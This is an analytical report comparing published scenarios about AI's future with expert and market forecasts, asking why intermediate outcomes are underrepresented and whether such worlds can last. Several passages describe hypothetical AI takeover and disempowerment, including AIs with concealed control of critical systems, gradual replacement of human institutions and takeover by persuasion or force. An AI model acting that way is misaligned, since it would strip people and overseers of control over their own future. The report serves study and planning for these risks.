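Take-Off is the only one of the five endings that may not be intermediate. Its AIs have significant control over critical systems and could coordinate to cause severe harm, but they haven't yet done so. This resembles late 2029 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, when humans have lost control but most don't know it. If humans have already permanently lost control in Take-Off, only four of the five endings are intermediate.

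Each scenario also has a short outlook to 2040, but it lists possibilities rather than continuing the story. In Slow Burn, for example, AI's economic legacy might resemble that of computers in the 1990s, or a sudden breakthrough might catch institutions unprepared. The code therefore uses 2030 as the last date.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities either. It leaves out anything the British government might do, because policymakers are supposed to add their own plans. It notes that the right intervention could produce better futures than the ones shown. The office added Augmented Growth, which has no counterpart in the previous set it developed in 2023, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

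Three of the 13 intermediate endings in these two sets (A Bright Winter, Slow Burn and Open Frontier) require AI progress to slow down and stay slow. The Plateau timeline that leads to A Bright Winter already looks dated, because its AI agents still struggle with long tasks in 2026. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But AI keeps improving in the other ten endings, so rapid progress is not a reason to dismiss them.

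### Collections that are hard to count

Several other collections are relevant but have no endings that fit the code. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) offers four scenarios as a baseline for studying AI's impacts: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. It defines them by what AI can do and leaves open how well people live. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes four futures for 2030, based on how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it, but covers only jobs.

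For AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), participants at two small workshops wrote short, concrete histories of the future and revised them until readers had no more objections to their realism. AI Impacts hoped that a wide range of stories would reduce bias in how people think about AI, and particularly wanted to know whether abstract ideas about extinction or safety could be turned into believable events. The writers had no systematic way of choosing what to write about, so a count of their endings would mostly reflect who came to the workshops and what interested them.

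The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* now lists 73, most of them described in two or three sentences. Its headings allow a rough count:

| Heading | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| No AGI, and humanity survives | 19 |
| AGI exists, humanity survives, and things are "somewhat normal" | 23 |
| Humanity dies out, with or without AGI | 11 |
| AGI exists, and humans become very different | 11 |
| AGI exists, and the universe gets "optimized" | 9 |

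If the first two rows count as intermediate, they make up 42 of the 73 futures, or 58 percent. But the headings are only a loose guide to which futures are intermediate. The "somewhat normal" futures include one in which AI keeps some humans the way a zoo keeps animals, and the "very different" ones include a society where humans, robots and digital minds trade peacefully and respect each other's property.

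The list also shows why the number of scenarios is a poor guide to their probability. Readers could propose any future that was distinct enough and that the compiler thought had at least a 0.01 percent chance. Seventy-three futures at that minimum would total less than 1 percent.

### Two stories that depart from the usual pattern

*A Medium Scenario* and *Slopworld 2035* are single storylines in which AI never becomes superintelligent. The first ends in an intermediate world and the second in nuclear war.

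Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues wrote *A Medium Scenario* in response to the *AI 2027* team's request for alternatives. They wanted to describe a plausible future in enough detail to identify dangers worth preparing for, and expected to get many specifics wrong. In their story, AI becomes reliable and able to work for long periods, but its general intelligence stops improving much. In spring 2027, about 4 percent of people are still clearly smarter than the best AI, which keeps AI from taking over most scientific research but doesn't save most jobs.

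The humanoid robots go on sale in the winter of 2028–29. Soon afterwards, with unemployment at 15 percent, the United States introduces a basic income of $1,000 a month. By the end of 2029, the economy is growing by 20 percent a year and a quarter of the workforce is unemployed. A social network starts generating whatever videos and virtual friends will keep each user watching. Humanity never works out how to give AI the right goals, but no AI is clever enough for this to be fatal.

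The story's AI is weak only by comparison with superintelligence. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues thought it nearly certain that AI would have effects at least as large as those in the story within five to ten years. They also offer an unusual argument that the world might stop there. If civilisations normally went on to build superintelligence, it would probably spread across the galaxy, and astronomers should have seen signs of it. The absence of such signs is easier to explain if civilisations normally settle into contented distraction. This is weak evidence at best, because intelligent life might be very rare.

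Commenters mostly argued about the ending. One said that any religious group or subculture that kept having children would grow exponentially and eventually refill the world. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues replied that, if everything else in the story happened, they would give about a 70 percent chance to a massive fall in population, though not to extinction as a direct result. Another reader doubted that progress would stop in a world with automated laboratories. A third praised the scenario for not relying on breakthroughs that haven't happened, but thought superintelligence might still arrive without warning from a completely different line of research.

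*Slopworld 2035* is a satire about people who trust AI too much. A company called Vastum replaces 99 percent of an architecture firm's staff with a chatbot. A developer uses the chatbot to design a block of flats and gets a building with no boiler room, incurable mould and pipes in the wrong place. He still makes more money than he would have with human architects, so the method spreads. Companies and governments dismiss experts in one field after another, planes crash, and the power supply becomes unreliable. Finally, an AI early-warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age.

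The story's writer thinks this scenario is very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would probably fight back much sooner, but still more likely than the usual AI takeover stories. It requires much less capable AI and could happen even if that AI were trying to help.

This report tentatively classifies the ending as extreme, because the writer describes the story as one in which AI disempowers and destroys humanity, and civilisation does not recognisably continue. The classification is uncertain because survivors remain and might rebuild, which would make the ending intermediate by definition. Until the missiles launch, the world is clearly intermediate, with worse buildings, worse science and a few very rich companies.

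Weak AI therefore doesn't guarantee an intermediate outcome, although some formal models assume that it does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the future into branches. If transformative AI never arrives, the result is more of the same. If it arrives but does not take over, economic growth is faster but does not explode. If it does take over, the result is either abundance or doom, depending on whether the AI shares human goals and accepts correction. With p₁ as the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ as the probability that it then takes over, the first two branches give:

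intermediate share = (1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁p₂

If p₁ is 80 percent and p₂ is 25 percent, the intermediate share is 80 percent, however good or bad a takeover would be. The formula usefully separates whether AI takes control from what it would do with that control. But *Slopworld 2035* would fall under "more of the same", because its AI is neither transformative nor in charge. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* doesn't fit either, since humans keep control and still get something close to utopia. The more likely futures like these are, the more the formula overstates the intermediate share.

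### What earlier reviews counted

Reviews of the scenario literature have mostly sorted scenarios by properties other than how they end. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of publications in a large computing library and found 59 papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. They recorded what the scenarios contained and who wrote and evaluated them, but their research questions were about why researchers use scenarios and how much ordinary people take part.

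The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to find out what people affected by a technology need and value. Another 12 aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures, and ten tried to anticipate threats. Barnett and colleagues' examples include health advice from voice assistants for older people and smart devices in social housing. These scenarios depict ordinary societies with one new technology, so nearly all would probably count as intermediate. Adding them to the comparison would make intermediate scenarios look overwhelmingly common, but few of them address how AI might affect the future of humanity as a whole.

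Other reviews start from a narrower selection. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works and estimates how much harm each would do. The scenarios range from human extinction in *AI 2027* to AI systems that impose widespread blackouts to balance an electricity grid. So even some loss-of-control scenarios are intermediate, but a review limited to them can't show how common intermediate scenarios are overall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mainly distinguishes slow take-offs from fast ones, which doesn't determine how good or bad the outcome is.

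### Forecasts and scenarios side by side

Because there is no census, the comparison below uses this report's count of a chosen list of scenarios. The list consists of the nine widely read works, the two alternative stories and the two sets, which have 27 endings between them. The last column shows how the figures change under other reasonable readings.

| Forecasts or scenarios | Period or last date | Intermediate | Other readings |
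|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: AI researchers, 2023 | Long run, assuming HLMI | 68% | 58–63% |
| Forecast: expert panel, 2026 | 2040 | At least 89% | At least 65% |
| Forecast: Metaculus | 2050 | 64–67% | None calculated |
| Forecast: people concerned about AI, 2023 | 2100 | 37% | Up to 79% |
| Forecast: sceptics of AI risk, 2023 | 2100 | 81% | Up to 99% |
| Forecast: Manifold | 2150 | 50–57% | None calculated |
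| Scenarios: widely read single storylines | 2026 to 2040; one undated | 3 of 10 (30%) | Up to 5 of 10 |
| Scenarios: two alternative stories | 2035 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Scenarios: two sets | 2028 to 2196 | 13 of 15 (87%) | As few as 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Scenarios: all of the above | 2026 to 2196; one undated | 17 of 27 (63%) | 15 to 20 of 27 (56–74%) |

The widely read storylines have far fewer intermediate endings than most of the forecasts suggest, while the sets have at least as many. Across all 27 endings, the intermediate share is close to the researchers' 68 percent, but that is mostly a coincidence, since adding another set would raise the share and adding a few more famous stories would lower it. Counting by ending also gives a set with ten endings ten times the weight of a book with one. If each of the 13 works has equal weight, the intermediate share falls to about 45 percent.

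The two sets are not fully independent either. The Centre for Future Generations used much the same method as the British government's earlier scenarios, and saw their publication as support for that choice of method. Two of the researchers behind the OECD scenarios also contributed to the Centre's project.

The year a scenario ends explains much of the difference between the sets and the famous stories. Of the 16 endings set in 2030 or earlier, 14 are intermediate, compared with three of the ten set later (Licensed Utopia, Unstable Pause and *A Medium Scenario*). Classifying the doubtful cases differently would put that second count anywhere from two to five. Eleven of the 15 endings in the sets are set in 2030 or earlier, so the sets would have many intermediate endings even if their writers expected an extreme outcome later.

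This weakens the case that scenario sets fill the gap. The expert panel gave intermediate outcomes at least a 65 percent chance by 2040, and probably much more. Nine of the ten later endings fall between 2031 and 2040, but only three of those nine are intermediate. The mismatch between the forecasts and published scenarios is therefore mainly in the 2030s, though nine endings are too few to measure it precisely.

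Good intermediate futures are particularly scarce. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave "on balance good" an average of 29 percent, more than any other answer. Only three of the 27 endings clearly match it: A Bright Winter, Licensed Utopia and Augmented Growth. Milder readings of *The Gentle Singularity* and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would raise the number to five. Most of the other intermediate endings involve conflict, mass unemployment, widespread cybercrime or companies that governments can't control, although researchers gave "on balance bad" only 18 percent. A reader of these sets could easily conclude that anything short of utopia will be bad, though planners have good reason to concentrate on trouble because a pleasant future is a weak test of a plan.

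It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from readers' choices. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios and regularly ask for them, so the sets have an influential audience. But there are no readership figures to compare with the almost one million people who visited *AI 2027* within a few weeks. The famous storylines were also on the list because they were famous. Testing whether readers prefer extreme endings would require a sample of single storylines that hardly anyone read. If those were just as extreme, the gap would come mostly from how people write single stories, not from readers' tastes.

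## Is an intermediate world a lasting outcome or a stage on the way to an extreme?

An intermediate world can last indefinitely, but only if its chance of reaching an extreme shrinks over time. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are irreversible, and flourishing counts as extreme only if it lasts, so a world that reaches either extreme stays there. An intermediate world can still move to either one. If its chance of doing so is the same every decade, however small, it will almost certainly reach an extreme eventually, though that could take centuries.

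### The case for only two outcomes

Some people who expect superintelligence think long-run outcomes are bimodal, meaning that almost all the probability falls on very good futures and very bad ones. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. AI will eventually far exceed human ability, because nothing will hold it near the human level for good.
2. AI that powerful will determine what happens to humanity.
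3. If its goals conflict with human ones, humans will lose control permanently.
4. If its goals don't conflict, it will solve problems such as disease and poverty so fast that the world soon becomes something like utopia.

If all four are true, an intermediate world is just the period before superintelligence arrives. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* treats the simplest version of this story as what people have taken away from years of discussion on LessWrong, rather than as any particular thinker's position.

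Nick Bostrom has come close to endorsing the bimodal view. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best possible path over time. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote both points in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against that view.

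Bostrom defends something like the first premise in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he finds it implausible that technology will stop advancing at its present level or not far above it. If the world economy kept growing as it had in the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. If people could divide the work into feasible steps, technical difficulty would only delay progress. It would stop progress for good only if every route required enormously complex systems that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they think the technology is impossible or merely slow to arrive, and whether they would still doubt it if people had 10,000 years to develop it.

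He also considers an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and that balance seems too delicate to last forever.

These arguments are about how large the change would be, not how good, so the bimodal view depends on the other premises to rule out a strange future that mixes good and bad.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument for catastrophe to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives into the far future only if one of them is false. For example, a scientific barrier might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. But a ban protects people only while it holds, so anyone relying on a ban has to explain why it would never fail.

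### A 10 percent chance per decade

Suppose an intermediate world has a probability h of moving to an extreme in each decade. The share of such worlds still intermediate after n decades is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 10 percent, 59 percent are still intermediate after five decades and 35 percent after ten. The table compares this with two other assumptions.

| Chance of reaching an extreme | After 1 decade | After 5 decades | After 10 decades | After 100 decades |
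|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2% every decade | 98% | 90% | 82% | 13% |
| 10% in the first decade, then half as much in each later one | 90% | 82% | 81% | 81% |

The first and last rows are identical for the first decade but completely different after a thousand years, so a forecast for the next ten or fifteen years is very weak evidence about the long run. The long-run outcome depends on whether the danger, or the opportunity, eventually passes.

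The average chance of moving to an extreme can also fall over time without any single world becoming more stable. Suppose half of all intermediate worlds are stable and each of the others has a 20 percent chance per decade of moving to an extreme. The average chance starts at 10 percent, then falls as stable worlds make up a growing share of those still intermediate. After a century, 55 percent of the worlds are still intermediate, compared with 35 percent if every world had the same 10 percent chance each decade.

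The same problem affects predictions that the world will carry on because it usually has. The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* quotes the writer Freddie deBoer, who calls this "always the best bet you can make". If the chance of an extreme were 10 percent in each decade, the bet would win nine times out of ten over a single decade but lose about two times in three over a century.

Forecasters seem to expect the danger to fall over time rather than stay constant, judging by the thousand-year survey in the project that brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics. The concerned group's answers imply that the chance of a very bad outcome per decade is about 5 percent before 2100, 0.5 percent in the following century, and 0.02 percent after that. The sceptics' answers imply about 1 percent per decade until 2200 and 0.3 percent afterwards. These are rough figures from the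 medians of two small groups, and very bad outcomes included some that humanity could survive. The concerned group may also expect the danger to fall because they think the world will by then have reached something like utopia.

### What could keep the world in the middle?

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* lists several replies to the bimodal argument, with little support for any of them. One is that no single AI or group will be in charge, so the future will remain a compromise among many parties, as the present is. Another is that weaker AI will change the world, probably making it more resilient, before anyone builds an AI that could take over. An AI may also be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything else. Giving AI acceptable goals may be fairly easy, even if humanity never uses AI for any grand moral project, and people may be able to trade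 with AIs whose goals differ from theirs. Each of these points, if true, would weaken the second, third or fourth premise.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that if groups with different values compromise by dividing up the world's resources, and later those of space, the value of the future depends on how much each group controls, which could be any amount. Even a single ruler would not guarantee an extreme result, because an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.

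Their other main reply is that people should be unsure whether the bimodal view is true. Suppose someone thinks the view, which rules out intermediate outcomes, has an 80 percent chance of being right, and would give those outcomes a 70 percent chance if it is wrong. The overall probability they should give intermediate outcomes is then 14 percent. Confidence in the bimodal view therefore lowers this probability a great deal, but doesn't reduce it to zero unless the person is certain.

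Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes several ways a compromise could last. Two rival countries could sign a treaty and build AI whose goal is to enforce it. They could store copies of that AI in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goal. Rivals might also be unable to conquer each other, especially if they controlled separate star systems, since a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack from so far away.

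A government could reach this position gradually. It might be secure for 10 years, use that time to gain the means to stay in power for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It resembles the last row of the table, where the chance of leaving keeps falling. MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

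Most of these mechanisms depend on very advanced AI, so they could preserve a world transformed by AI but not the present one. They would preserve a cruel world as effectively as a fair one, and MacAskill worries that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually cruel.

Whether a permanent tyranny counts as intermediate depends on the definition. MacAskill and Assadi count an inescapable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a future without advanced AI would stagnate forever, a loss comparable to extinction. If every permanently disappointing future counts as a catastrophe, the claim that intermediate worlds can't last is partly true by definition. The code for scenario endings avoids this problem by counting a human tyranny as large change and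 a stagnant world as little change, however long they last.

Divided power might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which AI replaces people in the economy, then in culture and government, without any AI seizing control. Eventually institutions would no longer serve human interests and nobody could reverse the process, but the world would look intermediate for most of the transition.

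Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or influence usually organise and resist, so the process could branch or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt that an extreme outcome is inevitable, but it doesn't show that an intermediate world would be stable, because Jedlička also expects major social conflict, possibly provoked by the mere expectation of superintelligence.

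### Surviving without flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a world which avoids catastrophe probably won't end up close to the best possible one, contrary to the fourth premise of the bimodal argument. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century above 80 percent, but expects the resulting future to be less than 10 percent as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve.

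*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in the same series, defines these percentages using gambles. For example, a future is less than half as good as a near-best one if a coin toss between the near-best future and early extinction would be better than the lesser future for certain.

If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are 10% as good as the best feasible one, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill thinks progress on the second goal is probably harder, and concludes only that the two goals deserve roughly similar priority.

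He and Moorhouse think futures in which humanity survives will fall short because a great future requires getting many things right at once. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, they represent a future's value as the product of many factors. Five factors at 60 percent each would give 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of numbers between zero and one can't be negative, although some futures could be worse than extinction. A rare outcome may also be easy to reach if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

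An example from MacAskill and Assadi shows the practical stakes. In it, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but permanently make civilisation 5 percent worse. If an ordinary surviving future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would still choose the government.

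MacAskill's scale differs from the one used to code scenarios, which weakens the support these arguments give to intermediate outcomes. He thinks a free, rich and happy society that had solved today's worst problems might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future, but most people would call that society radical flourishing. His argument therefore shows that survival need not lead to anything near the best future, but not that a recognisable human civilisation will last.

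The possible futures might still form two clusters on MacAskill's scale. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, defends a weaker form of the bimodal view, in which most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best outcomes would leave civilisation less than a tenth as good. MacAskill's own estimate of less than 10 percent is compatible with that.

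### Slow institutions and fast research

The bimodal argument also depends on superintelligence acting on the world quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that people and organisations will set a slower pace. They sort opinions by how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between what AI can do and its effects. Many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

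Their main example is medicine, where AI might discover drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They ask whether trials could become faster too, instead of assuming the delay is fixed. This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. That essay compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected both utopian and dystopian visions. The new essay accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly.

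Slow institutions are a good reason to expect a low chance per decade of reaching an extreme, but not to expect that chance to fall to zero, particularly if reformers remove the obstacles. They also hold back utopia more reliably than catastrophe, because beneficial technologies such as new drugs need regulators' approval, while an AI takeover could happen without it. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by calling for society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

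On the same day, 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much more urgent view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

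All six now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model gives a median of February 2027 when adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, or somewhat later when also adjusted to match an estimate for May 2026.

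Others drew similar conclusions from METR's report. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Even the project's most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration the project calculated three months later. Because the model was this wrong in August, the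 November estimate could also be wrong, in either direction.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that progress on easily checked tasks carries over to open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result bears on whether AI can take over AI research, but it is weaker evidence about next year's models. Research that improves AI may also include plenty of work that is easy to check. The two groups could both be right if research accelerates sharply inside AI companies while hospitals, courts and most employers change slowly.

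Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, not whether the result will be good or bad. If they are right, much of the chance of reaching an extreme comes in the next few years instead of being spread over a century. Even then, how many worlds stay intermediate in the long run would depend on the chance in later decades. If half of all worlds reached an extreme in the first decade and the chance then dropped to 2 percent per decade, 42 percent would still be intermediate after a century, more than if the chance had been 10 percent per decade throughout. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier development followed by an international agreement, which would deliberately prolong the intermediate period.

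### What the dates do to the gap

Most of the forecasts compared with published scenarios have a fixed date, from 2040 for the expert panel to 2150 for the Manifold markets. But AI Impacts asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) without giving a date, and the poll of computer science professors didn't give one either.

Respondents to an undated question may have very different periods in mind, so their answers can differ even when their beliefs about AI are the same. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance of an extreme outcome in each decade after HLMI should give intermediate outcomes 59 percent if she takes the long run to mean fifty years, 35 percent if she takes it to mean a century, and almost nothing if she takes it to mean a thousand years.

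The panel's figure of at least 89 percent for 2040 and the AI researchers' 68 percent for the long run can therefore both be right. If 89 percent of worlds are still intermediate in 2040, the chance of leaving the intermediate state is about 8 percent per decade. At that rate, the share would fall to 68 percent in the early 2070s and 54 percent by 2100. If the researchers meant that 68 percent of worlds would stay intermediate forever, the chance of leaving must eventually approach zero. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume HLMI, which may not exist by 2040, so the two questions cover different worlds.

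A scenario's last date affects its code in the same way, so writers who agree about AI can seem to disagree when their endings are counted. Suppose two writers both expect that, from 2026, an intermediate world has a 10 percent chance per decade of becoming an extreme one. If each wrote endings as often as they thought them likely, the writer whose scenarios stopped in 2030 would write an intermediate ending 96 percent of the time, and the writer whose scenarios ran for a century would do so 35 percent of the time.

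When scenarios are compared with forecasts for similar dates, the scenario sets no longer seem to have too many intermediate endings. If intermediate worlds reach an extreme at a rate of 8 percent per decade, about 97 percent would still be intermediate in 2030, compared with 14 of the 16 endings (88 percent) set by then. The famous storylines nearly all stop by 2040, so the panel's forecast is a better comparison for them than the researchers' undated one. Only three of the storylines' ten endings are intermediate, so the gap is probably wider than the 68 percent figure suggests, although the panel's more cautious limit of 65 percent would leave it about the same.

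Those storylines could still be right about where the world is heading, even if their timing is wrong. A writer who expects an extreme outcome around 2100 might set it in 2035 to keep the story short and let the characters live to see it. The undated survey can't test this. Researchers could test it by asking the same people to divide their probability among the same five outcomes for 2040, 2100 and 2200, but nobody seems to have done so.

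## Should scenarios be written in proportion to their probability?

Scenarios don't have to be written strictly in proportion to their probability. Planners have good reason to spend more time on a disaster than its probability alone would justify, so the mismatch between AI forecasts and AI scenarios is not a fault in itself. It does harm if readers mistake the scenarios for a forecast, or if nobody tests plans against the futures that forecasters consider most likely. Climate researchers have argued about both problems since 2001. Their latest scenarios cover intermediate outcomes as well as extremes, but the researchers still don't assign them probabilities.

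### Why unlikely futures deserve attention

A scenario is a useful test of a plan if it exposes a weakness, and the most likely future may not expose any. Even an article in Quartz that calls for more attention to ordinary AI futures points out that regulators stress-test banks for crises that may never come. The consulting firm McKinsey warns companies against planning only for the scenario they consider most likely.

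The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave "on balance bad" outcomes an average of 18 percent and "extremely bad" ones 9 percent. If a bad outcome meant a loss to society of 10 units and an extremely bad one a loss of 500 (both numbers are invented), the expected losses would be 1.8 units (0.18 × 10) and 45 units (0.09 × 500). The worse outcome would be half as likely but have 25 times the expected loss, so a writer who gave it half as many pages would give too little space to the larger expected loss.

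However, writers should focus on the outcomes where scenarios would prevent the most loss, which may not be the ones with the largest expected loss. If scenarios about ordinary disruption led to plans that cut the loss from it by a quarter, they would prevent 0.45 units of loss. Scenarios about catastrophe would prevent as much if they cut its expected loss by 1 percent. Writers should therefore choose catastrophe if they think preparation can achieve that, and ordinary disruption if they think that nobody could do much about a hostile superintelligence or that another takeover story would add nothing to the existing ones.

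*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) questions whether planners need agreed probabilities. In the usual approach, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", experts estimate how likely each future is, and planners then choose the policy with the best expected result. They think this works badly under "deep uncertainty", when people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. They propose starting with a policy, running it through thousands of simulated futures, and separating those where it does well from those where it does badly. Planners can then look for cheap ways to protect themselves in the bad futures, and ask how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

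Suppose a safeguard in the invented example costs 2 units and would save 250 by halving the loss from an extremely bad outcome. It is worth buying if the probability of that outcome is above 0.8 percent. Two people who put the probability at 2 percent and 20 percent should both buy it, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. Someone who puts it at 0.4 percent should not, so the method reduces the need to agree on probabilities without removing it. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on analysts' judgement about which models, ranges and policies to include.

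### Likely categories and unlikely stories

A category of futures can be likely even if each story in it is unlikely. If the 68 percent probability that AI researchers gave to intermediate outcomes were spread evenly over twenty distinct stories, each would have a probability of 3.4 percent. A writer looking for the single most probable story might therefore reject every intermediate story.

But the extreme categories also split into many stories. An AI might take over by persuasion, by force or by slowly becoming indispensable, and it might then kill people, confine them or ignore them. If each extreme category were divided evenly into five stories, the 9 percent for "extremely bad" would give each story 1.8 percent, and the 23 percent for "extremely good" would give each 4.6 percent, which is more than any intermediate story has. With twenty stories per category, those figures would fall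 to 0.45 and 1.15 percent. The ranking depends on how finely someone divides each category, so a low probability for each intermediate story is no reason to prefer an extreme one.

For planning, it makes more sense to count the scenarios that need different preparations. Several routes to an AI takeover might call for much the same precautions, such as better security at AI companies and a reliable way to shut systems down, so one scenario could represent many. Mass unemployment, automated fraud and AI-assisted dictatorship have less in common, and a plan for one may be useless for the others. If that is right, intermediate futures need more scenarios than catastrophes do, even if each catastrophe deserves a more thorough one.

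### How planning methods leave out the centre

Some scenario methods exclude intermediate futures by design. In one common method, planners choose the two uncertainties that matter most to them, draw them as crossed axes, and write a scenario for each of the four corners. *Scenario planning*, a LessWrong post that draws on planner Peter Schwartz's work, calls the factors that differ between scenarios "critical uncertainties".

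The best-known example is the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2000. It contained 40 scenarios in four families, which differed along two axes, one running from a globalised world to a regional one and the other from economic priorities to environmental ones. Schenk and Lensink (2007) point out in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* that the report had no traditional business-as-usual case.

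A grid like this can miss most of the probability. Suppose each of the two uncertainties has a 20 percent chance of ending near one extreme, a 20 percent chance of ending near the other and a 60 percent chance of staying in between. If they are independent, each corner has a probability of 4 percent, and all four together have 16 percent. The scenarios leave out the other 84 percent, which consists of a 36 percent chance of a middling result on both axes and a 48 percent chance of a middling result on only one.

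Many practitioners avoid writing sets of three scenarios because users tend to take the middle one as the forecast and ignore the rest. But users often want a forecast. Schenk and Lensink report that when the OECD was preparing an environmental outlook, policy-makers from every member country except the Netherlands asked for a single reference scenario instead of several. The Uncertainty Project's *Scenario Planning* offers a compromise in which a group writes three or four scenarios, one of which is usually the "Official Future".

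Scenario sets built on a two-axis grid can favour contrast and still have mostly intermediate endings, because all four corners are intermediate if both axes stop well short of extinction and utopia. These sets leave out the centre of the grid, where every driver turns out about as people expect. The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions have a similar effect, because they allow no middle answer.

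### Ordinary trouble also needs a plan

The main argument for following the probabilities more closely is that readers may treat the amount of coverage as a sign of likelihood, whatever the writers intended. A second argument is that scenarios about superintelligence are unlikely to get organisations to plan for more familiar kinds of trouble. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* observes that most companies don't plan even for the kind of turmoil they have seen over the past decade.

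For AI, the Quartz article lists discrimination by hiring software, the erosion of the free press and job losses in particular industries. It argues that societies have solved comparable problems before, such as making commercial aviation safe through decades of crash investigations, training standards and maintenance rules. People had to start that work before they knew exactly what they needed. If everyone prepares for apocalypse or utopia and neither arrives, they will have spent years discussing the wrong outcomes.

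This is a good argument for writing some scenarios about likely futures, but a weak one for writing scenarios in strict proportion to their probability. A hospital that has tested its plans against two or three believable versions of the 2030s probably gains little from testing them against a tenth. Strict proportion would also require someone to decide what the probabilities are, which has been the main point of dispute in climate research.

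### Should climate scenarios carry probabilities?

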